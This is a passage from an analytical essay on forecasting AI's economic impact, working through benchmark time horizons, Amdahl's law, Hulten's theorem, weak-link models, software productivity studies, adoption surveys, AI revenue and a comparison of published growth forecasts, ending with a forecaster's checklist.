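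People can also use agents heavily despite these short horizons. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. When a survey asked what researchers would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are weak evidence because they are hypothetical and come from people whose employer sells the tools. But the spending suggests that an agent can be valuable long before it is reliable alone, as long as someone steers it.

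### What an average hides

The unweighted average across the six kinds of work in OpenAI's data is about 52%, but almost none of the six are close to that figure. It would mislead both a manager who runs training jobs and one who writes serving code, because it is too high for one and too low for the other.

The spread of success rates across tasks also affects when firms can hand work over to AI. Suppose two firms each have 100 tasks, and AI succeeds on 50% of attempts at both. In the first firm, every task has a 50% success rate. In the second, half of the tasks have a 99.9% success rate and the other half have a 0.1% rate. At both firms, the log-odds of success on each task rise by one a year, and the firm lets AI do a task unsupervised once its success rate reaches 99%.

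| Years from now | Uniform firm: average success | Uniform firm: tasks handed over | Split firm: average success | Split firm: tasks handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 5 | 99% | 100 | 56% | 50 |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 100 | nearly 100% | 100 |

The models improve at the same speed for both firms, but the uniform firm can hand over none of its work for more than four years and then all of it at once, while the split firm can hand over half today and no more for over a decade. For two years, a forecaster watching the average would see rapid progress at the uniform firm and none at the split firm, even though the split firm is saving much more labour.

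METR's data look more like the split firm, since GPT-5 either always solved or always failed most of the tasks near its horizon. The average then rises steadily only if there are tasks at every level of difficulty, so that each new model can do a few more. METR chooses its tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty, but the tasks in a real occupation may not be so evenly spread. The occupation's average could stall for years if the remaining tasks are all much harder than the ones AI already does.

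### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The choice of tasks can also make a forecast too slow. Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, argued that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks it can't yet do, so projecting only from current abilities would dramatically underestimate its impact. He accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI already does with at least minimal competence.

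His evidence is three past mistakes, each made by assuming that future AI would resemble the AI of the day. The economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed in 2013 that computers could do only what programmers could specify as explicit rules. Later, economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, because that was what the systems of the mid-2010s did well. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do, but left out question answering, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later.

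Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by only 0.7% over ten years. The estimate is based on studies of which tasks language models and computer vision could affect, so it excludes work that later systems might take on. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for better language models, but not for the AI of ten years from now.

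For tasks on which AI still scores near zero, Erdil starts from the human brain instead. Developers can already match estimates of the brain's computing power, the computation in a human childhood and, for most tasks, the amount of experience a person learns from, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil supposes that finding one would take at least as much computation as developers had already used, which he puts between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and at most 10⁴⁵, his upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely.

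If developers' total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. Erdil starts with about 20% and halves it to allow for errors in the model. But Erdil argues that the real probability should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can partly make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

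The result depends heavily on the upper limit, which is extremely uncertain. With a limit of 10⁴⁰, the chance would be 21% to 30%. Treating every power of ten as equally likely also reflects ignorance about where the answer lies and adds no evidence. Still, the argument has one advantage over a trend line. It doesn't imply a zero chance or a very distant date for a task merely because today's models fail at it.

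Later results partly support him. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles rose from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months. The 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index could be an equally poor guide to later scores. If its log-odds rose by one unit a year, the score would pass 50% in less than four years. If it instead kept rising by the same number of percentage points as in the first of those years, it would take about twelve.

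The log-odds may not grow steadily, though. If agents completed a few simple projects and were far from finishing the rest, the index would behave like the split firm and could stay low for many years. The 2.5% is consistent with either case. How close the failed projects came to a client's standard would be much better evidence of which one applies, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't record it.

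## From automated tasks to economic output

A forecaster who knew exactly which tasks AI could do would still have to work out how much more the economy would produce. In the invented forecast, AI halves the cost of office work that makes up 40% of wages, and the forecaster treats the 20% cost saving as a 20% rise in output. If wages are the only cost and the country spends the saving on more of the same goods, it gets 1/0.8 times as much, a rise of 25%. This error is small compared with her others, but it grows quickly as AI covers more of the work.

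### How much faster the whole job gets

Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the hours in a job and does that work *s* times faster. The other hours take as long as before, so the job now takes (1 − *a*) + *a*/*s* of its old time, and the speed-up is

1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the overall speed-up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program that must partly run in sequence. If AI does half of a 100-hour job ten times faster, the job takes 55 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If AI does its half instantly, the job still takes 50 hours, a speed-up of 2 times.

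| Share of the hours AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Whether AI is ten times faster or instant hardly matters when it covers 10% of tasks, but it matters a great deal when it covers 99%. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* draws the same lesson from a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, in which productivity keeps growing only if the share of work left to people shrinks and AI gets much faster at the rest.

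Steady gains in coverage therefore have small effects at first and large ones near the end. If AI does its tasks instantly and its coverage of a job rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, the job gets 11% faster in the first year, 20% faster in the fifth and 100% faster in the ninth, when the total speed-up goes from fivefold to tenfold. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would predict a twofold speed-up by year 9. Spreading the tenfold speed-up evenly over the nine years would predict a sixfold speed-up by year 5, when the true figure is twofold.

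Errors in measuring coverage also matter most when coverage is close to 100%. Mistaking 55% for 50% lowers the limit from 2.2 to 2, while mistaking 95% for 90% lowers it from 20 to 10. Nobody can yet measure AI's coverage of an occupation to within five percentage points.

Each time the share of tasks that AI can't do halves, the limit doubles, so the timing of the large effects depends on how fast that share shrinks. Windows on Theory derives a very fast pace from METR's chart by assuming that the share of tasks that take people longer than some time *T* falls in proportion to 1/*T*. Every doubling of the time horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. With a doubling time of six months, coverage would rise from 50% to 97% in two years, and the limit from 2 to 32. The post itself calls this assumption extremely aggressive, because firms don't adopt everything that AI can do.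 As a milder alternative, it suggests that AI takes over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, the same rise in coverage would take 29 years.

The historical pace is slower still. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, halving about every 40 years. These estimates are rough because they come from asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over. Even if they are wrong by a factor of two, AI would have to automate work dozens of times faster than past technology to meet the two-year schedule.

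### Hulten's theorem and the 0.7% estimate

When the changes are small, economists can use a simpler rule. If a firm spends $10 of every $100 on invoicing and AI cuts the cost of invoicing by 20%, the firm saves $2, or 2%. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that a similar sum works for a whole economy:

productivity gain ≈ share of total cost spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

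Acemoglu's estimate, which Erdil criticised for leaving out the work of later AI systems, applies this rule. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists most of its inputs. AI could affect tasks that make up about 20% of American work, and firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour is a little over half of their total cost, so AI cuts that total by 14.4%. The gain is then 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over ten years. The 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper gave an upper limit of 0.71%, or 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are harder to learn.

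For a change this small, Hulten's rule is almost exact, since 1/(1 − 0.0066) also gives a rise of 0.66%. Economists who dispute the figure have therefore mostly challenged its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept the formula but interpreted the evidence on each input differently, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times the annual gain implied by the 0.66% figure.

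The 23% looks like the weakest input because it depends on what AI costs. Windows on Theory estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold or more each year. If firms found it worthwhile to use AI on every exposed task, the same formula would give 2.9% with no improvement in AI's capabilities.

Other critics object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover the whole economy but sets aside the most important channels, such as faster research. It also argues that using more computing in research could by itself double productivity growth. The post is right about the scope, but the doubling is an unmeasured possibility. The published version of the paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), does state that its result holds as long as AI works by cutting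 costs and raising productivity task by task.

Hulten's rule fails for large changes because the cost shares shift. The next table shows an economy in which AI does half of the work and doubles its speed every year, while people do the other half at a constant speed. The economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions.

| Year | Speed of AI at its half | AI's share of total cost | Output | Output if AI's share stayed at 50% |
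|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 1.78 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 1.88 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 1.94 | 5.66 |

A forecaster who applied Hulten's rule every year with the original share would predict almost three times the true output by year 5, because AI's half of the work becomes so cheap that further cost cuts save almost nothing. The rule can also underestimate output if AI spreads to new tasks, because a forecast that fixes the affected share at 4.6% leaves them out.

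### Weak links

The table assumed that inputs are used in fixed proportions, as in a recipe that needs two eggs however cheap flour becomes. Economists measure how readily buyers change these proportions by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0, the proportions never change. If it is 1, buyers spend a constant share of their money on each input, and Hulten's rule works even for large changes. If it is above 1, an input takes over more of their spending as it gets cheaper. The dispute about AI and growth is largely about the σ between the tasks that AI does and those it doesn't.

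*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Output is then limited by the tasks that are hardest to improve, which economists call weak links. William Baumol described this mechanism, known as cost disease, in 1967. Tractors made food cheap, but people didn't eat much more of it, so farming's share of the economy shrank and services, where productivity rose slowly, came to dominate.

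If machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks every year, the economy in the model grows at a steady rate, and people still earn about two thirds of all income even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks. Output could therefore keep growing at the familiar 2% a year while AI took over one occupation after another. Growth speeds up only if the fraction rises. The fraction does rise in the example above, where coverage goes up by ten points every year, because ten points is a tenth of the remaining work at first and half of it by the end.

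Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share *c* of national income (GDP), output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *c*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this to software, about 2% of American GDP, and to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
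|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, set at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti find that an unlimited supply of free cognitive work, including that of lawyers, programmers and accountants, would raise output by about 18%, less than the United States has usually gained in a decade. At 0.75, output would more than triple. A forecaster who has the capability trend exactly right can therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten about its effect if she picks the wrong σ. The evidence on σ is thin, particularly for AI. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it describes substitution between capital and labour, which is related to substitution between tasks but not the same.

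Their reading of history also suggests that automating more tasks matters more than improving machines at tasks already automated. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, or 57% with σ at 0.1. Firms switch a task to a machine roughly when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing, and the gain comes afterwards as the machine keeps improving. The gain therefore only starts when AI matches people at a task, which is the date benchmark forecasters try hardest to predict. Because AI prices have fallen so fast, the rest of the gain may follow soon.

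Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. This is impossible in a real economy, but it happens in the model because no weak links remain to limit growth.

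In the slower version, Jones and Tonetti compared an economy in which people always keep 3% of the tasks with one in which machines eventually do everything. Growth eventually becomes very low in the first and explodes in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Past output is therefore a poor guide to the final ceiling, as is the early part of an S-curve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

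The estimates are still changing. Jones and Tonetti label their March 2026 draft preliminary, and Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, while the draft gives a little under 10%. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and mainly for that reason expects at least 30%. This disagreement is about how fast AI will spread to new tasks and is compatible with all of the model's equations.

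### Multiplying quality

In the models so far, a weak link is a task done slowly, but it can also be a task done badly. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on an idea named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In its model, task qualities multiply together, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. A worker has fixed hours, and when a machine takes over a task, she spreads those hours over her remaining tasks.

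In a hypothetical example, a consultant writes a report by spending ten hours on each of four tasks. Each task's quality is proportional to the hours she spends on it, with ten hours giving a quality of 1. The report's value is the product of the four qualities, so it starts at 1. If an AI does two of the tasks as well as she did, she can spend 20 hours on each of the others, which doubles their quality and raises the report's value to 4. The speed-up formula, with half of the hours covered, gives a maximum of 2. But if the AI's quality on its two tasks is only 0.5, the report is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, the same as before. In that case she would do better to give the AI only one task, which raises the value to about 1.19.

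The value of automating a task depends on which other tasks the firm has automated and on how good the machine is. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt AI for a bundle of tasks at once, so adoption may jump even while AI improves smoothly. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Forecasts that add up the share of tasks exposed to AI, as if the tasks were independent, will then overstate how many workers AI displaces.

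### What changes when AI arrives

The 18% for cognitive work assumes "no other changes", in Jones and Tonetti's words, so the lawyers and accountants whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. They could instead all move into the work that still needs people and do it as well as those already there. In that case, if cognitive work, other work and capital each make up a third of the economy and σ is 0.3, the labour in the remaining jobs doubles, and the gain in output rises from 19% to 48%. That is the upper end, since an accountant can't become a good nurse in a month, and buildings and machines become the new weak link. Over a decade or two, though, people change jobs and firms build more.

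Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, think output could still rise massively before reaching a ceiling, even if regulation or a preference for goods made by people keeps large parts of the economy out of AI's reach. Jones and Tonetti's formula partly supports this. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of the economy, measured by share of GDP, output would rise 3.6 times with σ at 0.3, before any worker changed jobs. Spread over 20 years, that is an extra 6.6% a year, three times the growth Americans are used to. Weak links limit total output, but reaching a high limit quickly would still mean faster growth than any rich country has seen.

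*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models automation that depends on data and finds that even when machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law in time. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to the years elapsed and takes ten years to fall from 20% to 10%, it would take another twenty to fall to 5%. In Windows on Theory's aggressive case, by contrast, the share halves every six months.

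Firms can also redesign the work so that fewer weak links remain. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and lets AI carry out several neighbouring steps in a row, called a chain. Suppose a claim goes through six steps, AI can do five of them, and a person needs ten minutes to check the output of each chain. If the five steps are neighbours, she checks once. If the step that only people can do sits in the middle, she checks twice. If AI could do only every other step, she would check three times, though AI would do only three steps. The paper's evidence fits this: steps that AI carries out tend to occur together, and a job uses less AI when the steps that suit it are scattered. A small improvement in AI that fills the gap between two chains can therefore save much more checking time than the same improvement elsewhere,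 so output can jump without a jump in benchmark scores.

Most changes to job boundaries may be worth little, however. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that when technology improves smoothly, tasks move between jobs quite freely, but moving the boundaries cuts costs only slightly. Larger reorganisations come when firms standardise how work passes from one job to the next, or when the number of jobs in the process changes.

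New tasks complicate the forecast further. Aghion and colleagues describe an explanation by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo for why centuries of automation haven't raised the growth rate: people may invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Checking a language model's output, for example, is a task nobody did in 2015. If this pattern continues, AI's coverage of the economy could stay constant even as its coverage of any fixed list of tasks, such as a benchmark or the O\*NET catalogue, rose towards 100%. Jones and Tonetti also point out that adding an essential task, which could be something like a new compliance form, can lower output where tasks are weak links.

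The theory is therefore compatible with very different outcomes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how much importance they give to weak links. The clearest measurements so far come from software, where AI made the most progress early on.

### Seventeen times the code and 30% more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share most open-source software. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work alone on a task they are given. They used public records and confidential Microsoft data to identify when each developer first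 used each tool.

Developers may adopt a tool just before a month that would have been busy anyway, so a before-and-after comparison could overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who was about as active in the same calendar week one year earlier, before most people had such tools, and compared their activity in the following weeks. Before the adoption date, activity in the two groups had followed parallel trends. The researchers also ran the same test on two products that don't use AI and found very small effects, which makes it less likely that the method itself produced the gains.

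The table shows a developer's activity after adopting all three generations, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage of production | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
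| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Gains are smaller at stages closer to the user. By the speed-up formula, an AI that instantly did 23% of the work between an idea and a release would increase releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which is lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. With a σ that low, even unlimited free code would add only a limited number of releases unless AI also took over reviewing and shipping.

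The estimate of σ assumes that the extra code is real output. If much of the 17-fold increase is padding, less real output was lost before release, and the bottleneck is milder than it looks. The release figure leaves out most developers, because the method only includes people who had released something in the eleven weeks before they adopted the tool. It therefore misses anyone who shipped a first product thanks to AI. The study covers adoptions only up to December 2025, so it provides little evidence about the much stronger agents of 2026. Anything else that changed from one year to the next also counts as an effect of the tools.

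The trend across generations is more encouraging for AI than the final figure alone. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%, and the cumulative rise reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete, by a further 20% with interactive agents, and by 30% in all. The gain in releases grew from autocomplete to interactive agents, but it started small, and autonomous agents have added little so far.

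More releases don't guarantee more use. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four large marketplaces: the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet the total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of them never attract even a modest number of users. Either the additional applications are poor or users need time to discover them, and the data are not enough to determine which. Similarly, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while the average quality fell.

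Hulten's rule can turn the release figure into a rough estimate for the whole economy. Thirty per cent more releases for the same effort is a cost saving of 23%, and multiplying that by the industry's 2% share of GDP gives a gain of about 0.5%. That is most of Acemoglu's ten-year total, from one industry and tools that came out within four years. But the estimate assumes that all developers gain as much as these adopters and that the extra releases are worth as much as the old ones, and the marketplace data give little reason to believe the second assumption. Extra company-internal software, which the study doesn't cover, could be worth more because a firm writes it for a need it already has.

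Earlier experiments give mixed results too. Most of the studies that Demirer and colleagues review find that AI raises productivity on particular tasks by 15% to 50%. In a randomised trial in 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI agents made experienced programmers 19% slower, while two other studies of agents found gains of 35% to 40%. These experiments mostly tested tools that are now at least a generation old, and none of them followed the work through to something a customer bought.

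### Adoption, profits and revenue

Outside software, economists have to rely on surveys. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. If the share keeps rising in a straight line, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, it would take about three and a half. The survey counts firms, not the amount of work they give to AI, so a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that runs thousands of agents.

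According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits are a poor measure of output, so this doesn't prove that the agents don't work. If every insurer in a market cuts the cost of handling a claim by a tenth, competition may force them to pass the whole saving to customers as lower premiums, leaving profits unchanged even though the country is better off. A firm that is rebuilding its processes around AI also has to pay for the new ones before it can drop the old ones. Still, the flat 37% is hard to reconcile with large savings, because the first firms to achieve them should earn more until their rivals catch up.

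AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown about as fast as METR's time horizons. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Unlike benchmark scores, revenue shows that firms and consumers are paying for these models.

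Together the two reported figures come to about $135 billion a year, roughly 0.4% of American GDP of around $30 trillion, though many of the customers live elsewhere. Revenue is what buyers pay, while the productivity gain is what they save beyond that. If $135 billion of AI replaces $270 billion of other costs, the net saving is $135 billion, but if it replaces only $135 billion, buyers break even and productivity gains nothing. Some buyers are presumably still experimenting and haven't broken even. Revenue could therefore triple in a year while the effect on output stays too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in GDP, which is roughly what the survey evidence suggests.

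If AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will grow from $135 billion to about $3.6 trillion in three years, or 12% of today's American GDP. Buyers could afford that only if AI were replacing a large part of the wage bill or raising output enough to show up clearly in surveys. If neither happens, revenue growth will have to slow sharply, and so will the investment that pays for the next generation of models.

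## What to check before drawing an economic conclusion

Few published forecasts cover the full path from rising AI capability to national output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced the most complete attempt, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, along with a web page where anyone can change the assumptions and see how the forecast changes.

### From computing power to growth in GATE

The technical paper *GATE* (2025) starts from effective compute instead of benchmark scores. Effective compute is the amount of calculation available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The paper converts the effective compute behind the best AI model into the share of tasks that AI can do. The conversion depends on the share AI already does, the effective compute at which that share starts to rise, and the effective compute at which AI could do essentially all tasks. Between those two compute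 levels, every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points to the share.

Suppose AI does 10% of tasks today, and its share starts rising when effective compute reaches 10²⁸ operations and hits 100% at 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds about 11 percentage points. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year, and AI's share rises by about 13 points a year. If the rise starts at 10³² operations instead, the share grows by about 25 points a year once it begins. The paper acknowledges that there is very little evidence for choosing these values.

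GATE then treats the computing power left over from training as "digital workers", which work alongside people on the tasks that AI can do. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another in the model (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 0.6), so those that get too little labor hold back total output. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which lets AI do more tasks. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), two of the model's developers report that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, compared with recent world growth of about 3% a year.

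The value of σ matters here. If AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantity and all the workers it replaced moved to the other 70%, the economy's effective labour would be multiplied by 2.5 with GATE's σ, but by only 1.7 with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. Potlogea and Ho found that stricter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent very fast growth. They also tried a version in which investors are unsure how far automation can go, developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, and replaced workers never find other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI did 40% of tasks.

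One of GATE's outputs is already far off. The model calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Adding uncertainty and research spillovers lowered the first year's investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems more likely, because GATE gives a single planner control of the world's spending and assumes that software can replace people even at physical tasks, without robots.

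Potlogea and Ho call GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own views, and warns that the numbers are unreliable. Forecasters can use GATE to see which assumptions produce explosive growth, but they should not quote its growth rates as predictions.

### Fourteen forecasts that differ 400-fold

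The table in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Five of them show why the estimates differ. These are Acemoglu's, GATE's, and those by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), and the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Work that AI affects |
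|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points | 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 points | About 10% of GDP, perhaps 15% within two decades |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points | Up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 points | All tasks within 20 years |
| GATE (2025) | 30 points | A share that rises with compute towards 100% |

The highest forecast is more than 400 times the lowest. The two highest assume that AI will become able to do more tasks until it can do all of them, while the others assume that its abilities stay roughly fixed. Goldman Sachs, for example, assumes that AI can do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Most of the gap therefore comes from whether the forecaster extends a capability trend at all.

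Some of the 14 forecasts in the table also share methods or inputs, so averaging them would count some of the same evidence more than once. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe uses Acemoglu's method and nearly the same inputs, yet its annual figure is about three times his, partly because it spreads the gain over five years instead of ten. Penn Wharton also uses his assumption that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of the tasks AI could affect. Erdil points out that this 23% comes from a study of computer vision, so it may not apply well to language models. The Bank for International Settlements took its direct productivity gain from earlier estimates, including Goldman Sachs's, and then modelled how it would spread through the economy.

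Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters to predict the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to say how likely each was. Most of the disagreement about the long run was about how capable AI would affect the economy. This is compatible with the table, because the published models differ greatly in how capable AI becomes, while the survey found that experts disagree about the economy even when they consider the same AI progress.

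### Coding agents and the choice to build or buy

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Ripon Malo, Zimeng Yu and Tong Qiu study whether longer AI time horizons could lead companies to build their own software instead of buying it. The best models' horizons at 50% success had already passed a working day. The trend fitted to METR's horizons for models since 2023, which doubles every 129 days, reaches a working week around December 2026 and a working month around September 2027. The trend fitted to models since 2019 reaches them in November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the projected dates are between September 2028 and August 2030 for a working month, and between January 2030 and August 2032 for a working year.

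A line fitted only to models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025 predicted shorter horizons than all eight later leading models achieved. The typical model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction, or nearly two doublings ahead. METR's autumn measurements suggest that the newer line is also too slow. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a working week in September, three months earlier than that line predicted, though on a different set of tasks.

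These dates still aren't a forecast of when customers will stop buying software, because a commercial product combines many tasks, and someone has to keep it working after release. The evidence on purchases is mixed. In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. But in the American national accounts, software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. The accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the in-house figure would not rise if a team wrote twice as much for the same pay.

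The paper also describes evidence that would count against its warning. In a 2026 survey of programmers, 18.6% of those who build software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors. If the warning is right, that share should be higher in comparable surveys by 2028, and the most exposed vendors should have fewer customers, lower prices or less revenue by 2031. If AI keeps improving while these measures stay flat, the strong form of the warning is wrong.

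### Nine checks

Most forecasts don't come with a test like this, so readers have to look for the missing figures. The checks below start with the benchmark and end with the economy.

1. **Distance from the data.** Find the longest task that people have actually been timed on, and count the doublings from there to the target. If the forecast doesn't give this length, use 30 hours, the limit of the tasks in METR's January suite.
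2. **Rival curves and windows.** Look for the date under at least two fitting periods and under a curve that levels off. If there is only one date, recalculate it with the doubling time halved and then doubled.
3. **Required reliability.** Find the success rate the work needs and the horizon at that rate. If the forecast gives only a 50% horizon, it describes AI whose work somebody still has to check.
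4. **Input growth.** Find out how much compute, money and research staff the forecast needs by its target date. If it doesn't say, repeat the calculation with compute growing at half the rate.
5. **Transfer to real tasks.** Look for success rates on tasks from the occupation in question, judged by people who do that work. If there are none, run a small trial. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes tests that cost 500 times less than GDPval and predict its results for each occupation better than general benchmarks do.
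6. **Share of hours covered.** Find the share of paid hours that AI could take over, which can differ greatly from the share of tasks. If the forecast doesn't give it, use a low figure and a high one and work out the result for both.
7. **Bottlenecks.** Find how many hours people would still need, including the time they spend checking the AI's work. If this is missing, calculate how much faster the job would be if AI did its part instantly, and treat that as the upper limit.
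8. **Adoption.** Find the share of output that comes from firms using AI for this kind of work. If only the share of firms using AI for any purpose is available, treat the result as a rough guess.
9. **A test on held-out data.** Find out how well the same method predicted results that were left out of the fit. If nobody has tested this, remove the last year's models, fit the line again, and use the size of the error as a minimum margin.

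### Does a month-long horizon mean that AI has automated most office work?

Someone might claim that AI will have automated most office work once a model has a 50% horizon of a working month (167 hours). This claim has some support, because most office tasks take far less than a month, and a model with that horizon and the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed on about 96% of one-hour tasks in METR's suite.

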